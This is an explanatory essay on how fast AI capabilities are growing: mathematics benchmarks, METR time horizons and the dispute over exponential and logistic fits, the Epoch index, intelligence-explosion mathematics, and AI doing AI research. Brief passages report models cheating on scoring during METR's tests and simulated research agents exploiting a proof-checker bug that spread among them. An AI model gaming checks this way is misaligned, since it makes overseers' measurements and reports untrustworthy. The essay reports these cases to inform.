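Models have improved very quickly at mathematics, where a program can check the answers to many problems. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard problems, contains the most difficult ones. When the tier appeared in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

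The two scores come from different versions of the test, but correcting faulty problems can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. The larger limitation is that the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a high score shows that a model can do very difficult mathematics but doesn't show that it can discover new mathematics.

The problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős seemed to offer a better test, because many are still unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing the problems, called this a misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had done useful library research by finding published papers that already contained one. A stronger case followed in January 2026, when AI systems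 produced a proof for problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously, with no known earlier solution.

That proof came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. Lean removes most doubt about whether an argument is valid. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, that nobody has proved it before, and that it is worth knowing. Some Erdős problems may have stayed open because few people tried them, so the number solved is a poor measure of how far a model surpasses mathematicians.

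On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function central to the study of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many come with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warns of possible errors in the rest.

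The manuscripts with Lean proofs are much stronger evidence than the others. Specialists have to referee the rest, which can take months for one difficult paper. If even a modest share of the major results are correct and new, the claim that language models can only repeat what people have written will be hard to defend in mathematics. But OpenAI chose what to publish, so the collection can't show how often the model fails.

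### Work that no program can mark

Mathematics is close to the best case for this kind of training. But a program can't mark an essay or a piece of career advice, so developers rely on people's judgements. Sutskever explained to Patel in 2023 that developers use people's feedback to train a reward function, which then scores the language model's answers automatically. The model can therefore train on far more answers than people could judge.

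A model trained on human judgements of its answers can surpass its judges to some extent, because people can recognise better work than they can produce. Most readers can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write a good one. But when the judges can no longer tell which of two answers is better, training rewards whichever looks better to them, even if it is a confident mistake. The imitation argument therefore still holds in a weaker form, with the ceiling set by what people can recognise rather than what they can do.

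Skill at checkable tasks may carry over to other work, but the evidence is mixed. Khatri and colleagues found some correlation between performance on the held-out math problems and on separate math tests. But when they trained with small batches of problems, performance on the held-out problems kept rising while scores on the separate tests stagnated early.

In November 2025, Sutskever described a wider gap to Patel, between models' test scores and their performance in real use. He suspected that developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests because they want good scores on release day. If the models also generalise poorly, that could explain much of the gap. Patel replied that in that case the researchers themselves were gaming the reward. Sutskever's company is betting on new research, so he has an interest in finding fault with current methods. But the mechanism he describes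 is plausible, and it would inflate scores most on the tests that developers watch most closely.

The European Broadcasting Union found frequent errors in AI assistants' answers about the news, which is consistent with this pattern, though those answers date from mid-2025. Current results for open-ended work are scarce. Such work is hard to train for because there is no quick way to check it, and this also makes it slow and expensive to measure, so models may have improved at it more than the published evidence shows.

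Programs can also take over checking that once required people. A proof once needed a human referee, but Lean can now do much of the checking. Software developers write tests that check their code automatically. Nobody has yet built a comparable check for legal advice or management.

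## How long a task AI can complete, and the dispute over the shape of the curve

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, which, unlike a benchmark score, has no fixed maximum. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. Time horizons grew from minutes in 2023 to hours in 2025. In early 2026, researchers disagreed about whether the growth was still exponential or had begun to slow.

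### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data between two formats, with rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

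Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours altogether. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

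p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the model succeeds at 97% of one-minute tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. This curve describes a single model, while the dispute is about how h grows from one model to the next.

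Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon h had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon but leave the rate much the same.

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons with a larger set of tasks, a version it calls Time Horizon 1.1.

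| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the January release. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The last figure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new estimates.

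According to the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. Growth would still be exponential, with no predicted limit.

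### A logistic curve with its bend in the past

Kwa and colleagues wrote in an appendix that data of this kind can't predict a plateau. The appendix also discussed a sigmoid. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) described its inflection point as far in the future and disputed that result in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

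Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but it can be estimated from their inflection date, 6 June, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original set of tasks, OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is twice that, or nearly three and a half hours. This is approximate, since the fitted curve need not pass through either model's data point.

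Comparing the ceiling with later models' scores requires adjusting for the change of tasks. GPT-5 scored 137 minutes on the original set and 214 on the revised one. If the ceiling rises in the same proportion, it is about 5.4 hours. Opus 4.5 had almost reached that level in figures METR published eleven days before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint. Opus 4.6 scored more than twice the adjusted ceiling, although its confidence interval just reaches down to that level, and Mythos Preview scored about three times the ceiling.

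### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which explains why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. It separates a language model's base ability, which comes from more data and larger size, from its ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train directly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

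Here d is the release date, b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. When b and r are both logistic curves, the best fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning ability at 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

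They also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which total ability is the product of several logistic curves. Each curve has a ceiling of 1, and their inflection points come at regular intervals. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each curve contributes about 1 to that sum until it nears its inflection point, and almost nothing once it is well past it. With three curves, the total grows at a rate of about 3, then 2, then 1, and then levels off. On a noisy chart, the first stages could easily be mistaken for a single exponential.

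The curve levels off because the model assumes that no fourth part arrives. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave it to others to judge whether another invention as important as reasoning is coming. Growth in the simplified product also can only slow down, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. Growth in the fitted version can speed up for a while, because the factor 1 + γ₂r stays at 1 until reasoning models appear and then rises.

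### Errors in minutes and errors in proportion

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
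| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The logistic curve was the only one of the five that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this particular error, which may help explain why it seems to fit much better than the others. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, which weights the models very differently. Three invented misses illustrate the difference.

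| Measured horizon | Prediction | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1 minute | 0.9 | 11.6 |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 | 0.48 |
| 137 minutes | 110 minutes | 729 | 0.05 |

When a curve is fitted to task lengths in minutes, a 20% miss on a recent model adds hundreds of times as much to the total error as a thirtyfold miss on GPT-2, so the fit depends almost entirely on the latest few models. When the curve is fitted to the logarithms of those lengths, the thirtyfold miss adds by far the most.

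Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with the horizon. An error of 20 minutes would be enormous for GPT-4 but is negligible for Opus 4.6. But a straight line through the logarithms cannot bend, so METR's good fit is weak evidence that the trend won't bend. A better test would fit both kinds of curve to the logarithms and then compare their predictions for models released afterwards.

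METR's original exponential also did badly by that standard. If horizons had doubled every 207 days from GPT-5's 214 minutes, they would have reached about 6.5 hours in February 2026 and 11 hours in July. METR measured about 12 hours in February and at least 16 in March.

Ge and colleagues list most of these problems themselves. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, their models have more adjustable constants than METR's, and nobody has checked whether base ability and reasoning multiply. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are. The version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though they still disclaim any rigorous forecast in the abstract.

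### A default for forecasters without a theory

In a May 2026 reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the logistic fit first in a list of forecasts that had wrongly predicted a trend would flatten. His evidence was a chart on which somebody had marked the next model released after the analysis. He was right to reject a ceiling of a few hours. But a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would still be growing at 98% of its initial rate when it reached 16 hours, so it can't be distinguished from an exponential using METR's series.

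Alexander's 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years follows from Lindy's law. If a forecaster comes upon a trend at a random moment, the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend that ends within two years will have lasted less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. The median time remaining is another seven years. Alexander says the trend should last that long "on average", but the mean is infinite because the chance of survival falls so slowly with time.

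The rule's answer depends heavily on whether the forecaster measures the trend's age in years or in training compute, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years if its age is measured in years, but only about another five months if it is measured in compute. At fivefold growth a year, that is how long developers would take to use as much compute again as they have used so far.

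The faster growth in METR's data began around the start of 2024, less than two and a half years before Alexander wrote, so under the rule it had a nearly even chance of ending within two years. The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people start to ask when a trend will end once it has become famous, which may be late in its life. And a list of trends that outlasted predictions of their end proves little by itself, since somebody could also list trends that stopped soon after forecasters predicted they would continue.

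AI forecasters also have enough information that they don't need a rule meant for people without any. For example, seven more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by about 78,000, and the money would run out well before then. Alexander's argument is strongest as a case for expecting a detailed model of the inputs from anyone who predicts a low ceiling.

### Too few long tasks

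More data from the same tests would not have settled the argument. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the organisation's enlarged task set as "now nearly saturated", and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. A strong model fails only a handful of the longest tasks, so a different result on one or two can move its horizon by hours. Timing people on tasks that last days is also expensive, and Cotra notes that the lengths of the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

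Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. A model that finds a flaw in the scoring program can pass a task without doing it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider either figure robust. The gap between them is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

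The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons, as Kwa and colleagues expected. ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. The growth rate could still be biased if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which METR's public data can't rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent growth would be faster than METR reports.

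Doubling the length of task an AI can complete may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a person takes. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing half-hour ones, while going from half an hour to five hours is a much bigger step.

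Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may reflect this easy stretch, but the stretch can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the leading models were already past it by then. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, a doubling time of just under four months.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked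 them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The disagreement about the curve is therefore partly about which tasks to measure. The length of tasks AI can complete could grow exponentially for tasks that a program can mark, but much more slowly for tasks that require judgement. The tasks METR added to test judgement are too new to show a trend.

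### Reliability and the 80% horizon

Because an employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time, METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon and doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. By early 2026, Mythos Preview had reached an 80% horizon of about four hours.

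A simple theory predicts a narrower gap. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then halves with each additional stretch of length h:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Under this rule, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, probably because tasks that take people the same amount of time vary greatly in difficulty for a model, so it usually fails even some of the short ones.

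The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the half-life rule gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR's logistic curve, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon, gives about three and a half minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, since Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. But a model that often completes a day's work could plausibly still need supervision on jobs that take a person 15 minutes.

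Estimates based on AI companies' own records are far lower than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used those records to estimate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

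Much of this gap may arise because a task's measured length depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours may take someone who knows the code ten minutes. The rest of the gap may come from unclear instructions and the messiness of real work. Models also did worse on METR's messier tasks, although they had been improving on those just as fast.

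Naam argues that, at 80% success, the companies' figures also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Since agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved.

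### An index of many tests, and a count of systems

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical model assigns an ability to each AI model and a difficulty to each benchmark, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks later, so the index has no fixed maximum. It gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. The top score rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and by about 14 a year from o1 to Astra.

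These scores can test for a plateau because the scale still has room for higher scores. Among the models METR has measured, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, according to Naam. A rise of 14 points a year would therefore mean a doubling roughly every four months, much like METR's recent series. The single logistic curve of Ge and colleagues puts most of the growth before the end of 2025, but the index shows no such slowdown. Their two-part model has been tested less, because it puts the flattening after July 2026 and Astra appeared only two months later.

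Companies' own versions of the index also show no slowdown. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved on that company's version 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to the company catching up with its rivals, which would not speed up the field as a whole.

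Some forecasters convert index scores back into hours. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used this method to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion assumes that five points will still equal a doubling of task length for tasks longer than METR could reliably measure.

The same models follow a straight line on Epoch AI's index and an exponential on METR's scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither shape is a property of AI ability itself. Each degree on a thermometer represents the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI has units like that, so nobody can say whether a step from one hour to two is as large as a step from ten to twenty. If Lewis is right, "exponential" describes the growth of a particular measure, and a claim about the speed of AI progress in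 general has no definite meaning. Forecasters can still ask whether models will pass a stated level, such as completing a month-long software project four times in five, because the answer doesn't depend on how the scale is spaced.

Logistic curves can also fit counts of AI systems well, though such counts don't measure ability. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. They estimate that the present wave grew fastest around 2024, and they expect deep learning to decline around 2035 to 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental discovery. They got similar dates from a count of AI papers.

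The data end in 2023, so the estimated peak in 2024 falls at the edge of the record, where logistic fits to early data tend to put it. Even if the date is correct, only the number of new systems per year peaked then. One general-purpose model can replace dozens of specialised systems for translation, captioning and answering questions, so fewer new systems can appear each year while the models improve faster than before.

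## AI that does AI research, and whether it moves the ceiling

So far, people have designed every AI system. Some observers conclude that progress will slow as machines approach their designers' ability. Others expect it to speed up at about the same point, because the machines will then be able to take over the design work.

### Human designers and machine designers

The argument for a slowdown is that designers may find it hard to test for abilities they lack, or even to recognise them. This applies equally to any designer. If Martians were building AI, progress might slow near the Martian level, and a machine that designs its successor might struggle to get past its own level. Still, AlphaGo Zero played Go far better than anyone who built it. The rules of Go determine which side wins, so its designers didn't have to judge the moves.

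Most work has no such rules. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, call this the evaluation problem: nobody yet knows how to score general intelligence above the human level, at least not quickly enough to guide training. They also consider whether machines that learn from human writing can form concepts that people don't already have. They think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward, would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism. To form such concepts, it might have to do experiments, which take as long as the physical processes involved.

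Even so, Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human level is unlikely, at least for groups of machines. A company can copy a trained machine exactly, run the copies faster and let them share what they learn. Millions of human-level machines might together count as a superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues define roughly as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Whether they would depends on how many problems a group can usefully divide up, which nobody knows.

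In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a speed-up. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Machine researchers could also be added much faster than human ones. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Universities need years to train that many people, but a company could run 20 times as many copies of a machine researcher as before within hours if it moved chips from other work. The copies would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

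### Whether better designers keep getting better

An intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to improve the next by enough to keep the process going. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea that they would with what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Harris (2024) explains in *Summary* that Chalmers supported the thesis only briefly, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. In his example, a small difference in design ability made a large difference in what they could produce, since Turing could design a computer and the average person could design hardly anything of importance.

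The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this evidence suggests only that the thesis holds at one point on the scale of intelligence, while an intelligence explosion requires it to hold all the way up. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not design a computer.

Thorstad also argues for diminishing returns by noting that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet it would be odd to call computers 33 million times as intelligent. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because intelligence has no unit of measurement. The rising number of researchers needed to improve chips is better evidence, though people did that research.

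Jaime Sevilla, whose group traced the growth of training compute, replied that standard economic models predict accelerating growth if AI can replace most workers and the extra output can pay for more AI, even when ideas become much harder to find. Thorstad answered that those models describe the economy, not the intelligence of machines, and that he had offered diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, not as proof. Another reader argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. If so, intelligence far above ours is possible, but we still couldn't infer how fast machines would reach it.

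### An explosion with a ceiling

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics behind this dispute. A common model is

dA/dt = k A^m

Here A is a machine's ability, k is a constant, and m describes the strength of the feedback. When m is 1, growth is exponential. When m is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. When m is greater than 1, it rises with A, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

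In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave the example of AI researchers that run on computers and work on making computers faster. If they take two years to double the speed, they then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. An endless series of doublings takes 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. In the equation, this corresponds to m = 2 and k = ¼.

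| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached if each doubling takes at least six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 7 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3.999996 | 12 |

The last column illustrates Ord's main point, that each round of improvement takes time because someone has to train a new model or build a new chip. Ord calls this time the generation time. He proves that growth in separate rounds can reach a singularity only if the rounds shorten towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite, which he thinks is very unlikely. With a minimum generation time of six months, growth becomes exponential after the third doubling, though speed still quadruples every year. Growth can also stay faster than exponential for ever without reaching infinity,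 for instance when dA/dt is proportional to A log A.

None of these curves has a ceiling, but Ord notes that a limiting term like the one in the logistic equation can give them one. Solomonoff's example then becomes

dA/dt = (A²/4)(1 − A/K)

If the ceiling K is 1,000, speed reaches 32 only five days later than it would with no ceiling, and it reaches 99% of the ceiling about two weeks after the end of year 4. If K is a million, speed reaches 99% of the ceiling within an hour of the end of year 4, so a ceiling a thousand times as high takes slightly less time to reach. In ordinary logistic growth, a higher ceiling takes longer to reach, but in an explosion like this one, the date of the bend would be almost no help in estimating the ceiling's height.

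Ord thinks a combination of these limits is plausible. Growth would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as machines shortened each round, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off because of the physical limits of computing, the limits of neural networks, or gaps in the training data. It might also stop early because of weaknesses in the AI that started the process. None of these limits is particularly connected to human ability.

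With faster research, present methods would reach any ceiling they have sooner. Faster research would raise that ceiling only if machine researchers found better methods, such as a replacement for neural networks or a way to learn from much less data. Ord points out that even unlimited computing efficiency might leave a machine worse than people at work that no program can score.

His analysis also supports Thorstad's objection, but it applies to arguments against an explosion as well as arguments for one. Without strong assumptions about the curve's shape, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because strong returns in one range can offset weak returns in another.

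### When the frictions take hold

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. They expect frictions to turn this growth into an S-curve long before it reaches a singularity. But machines have only just begun to automate AI research, and nobody knows when the frictions will become strong.

Besides limits on money and data, the likely obstacles include research getting harder as a field matures and experiments that machines can't speed up. Several forces may be speeding research up exponentially while others slow it down exponentially. If so, the outcome depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is hard to measure early on and may change later.

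The evaluation problem could make the feedback useless before slowing it down. In one experiment the report describes, a group of AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. Agents that do AI research could exploit a faulty score in the same way, raising it without making their successors any better at the work.

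### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the feedback could sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips. In their main model, three numbers must multiply to more than 1:

- the gain in algorithmic efficiency from extra research effort
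- the gain in research effort from better AI
- the gain in AI ability from better algorithms

They estimate the gain from extra research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where multiplying compute by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points. Each extra point on the index therefore has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

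Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

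At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. A 10% improvement in algorithms would then lead, through better AI, to a further 5.6% improvement, then about 3%, and so on, for a total of roughly 23%. The feedback would more than double the original improvement, but it would die out without new input from outside the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. The true figure would be lower if the engineers overestimated their gains, as they think happened, and also because a gain in engineering is usually larger than the gain in research as a whole. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been rising. If productivity doubled over the latest five points alone, each of those points was worth about 15%, right at the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its internal coding agents' share of research compute had grown a hundredfold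 in six months, which suggests that its researchers find them much more useful than before.

A self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow or brief. It might be confined to tasks with quick automatic checks, such as making a program run faster. Some improvements have low ceilings. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

Forecasters disagree about the likely effect. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast and the lower ones in the METR study could both be right, because an AI could do all the research and still have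 to wait for chips and experiments.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that outsiders need evidence from the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

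Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at level 3 or above, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Around 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time. At level 5, Claude would identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude does this.

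The index is a prototype based on Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also measures who does the work, not how fast the work gets done. Suppose 26% of the work took 26% of the time and Claude now did that part instantly. Research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Amdahl's law describes this limit on the benefit of speeding up one part of a process. Anthropic has already run into it, since people now struggle to review all the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

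The best public estimate of the change in pace is still METR's, which has Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If Naam is right that Anthropic was largely catching up with its rivals, Claude's research may not be the main cause of the speed-up.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines in *Research acceleration* as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The definition leaves people to choose the problems, but they still often help with the work too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

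Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, and authors may prefer their own approach. Still, the outcome fits the idea that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging what makes it worthwhile.

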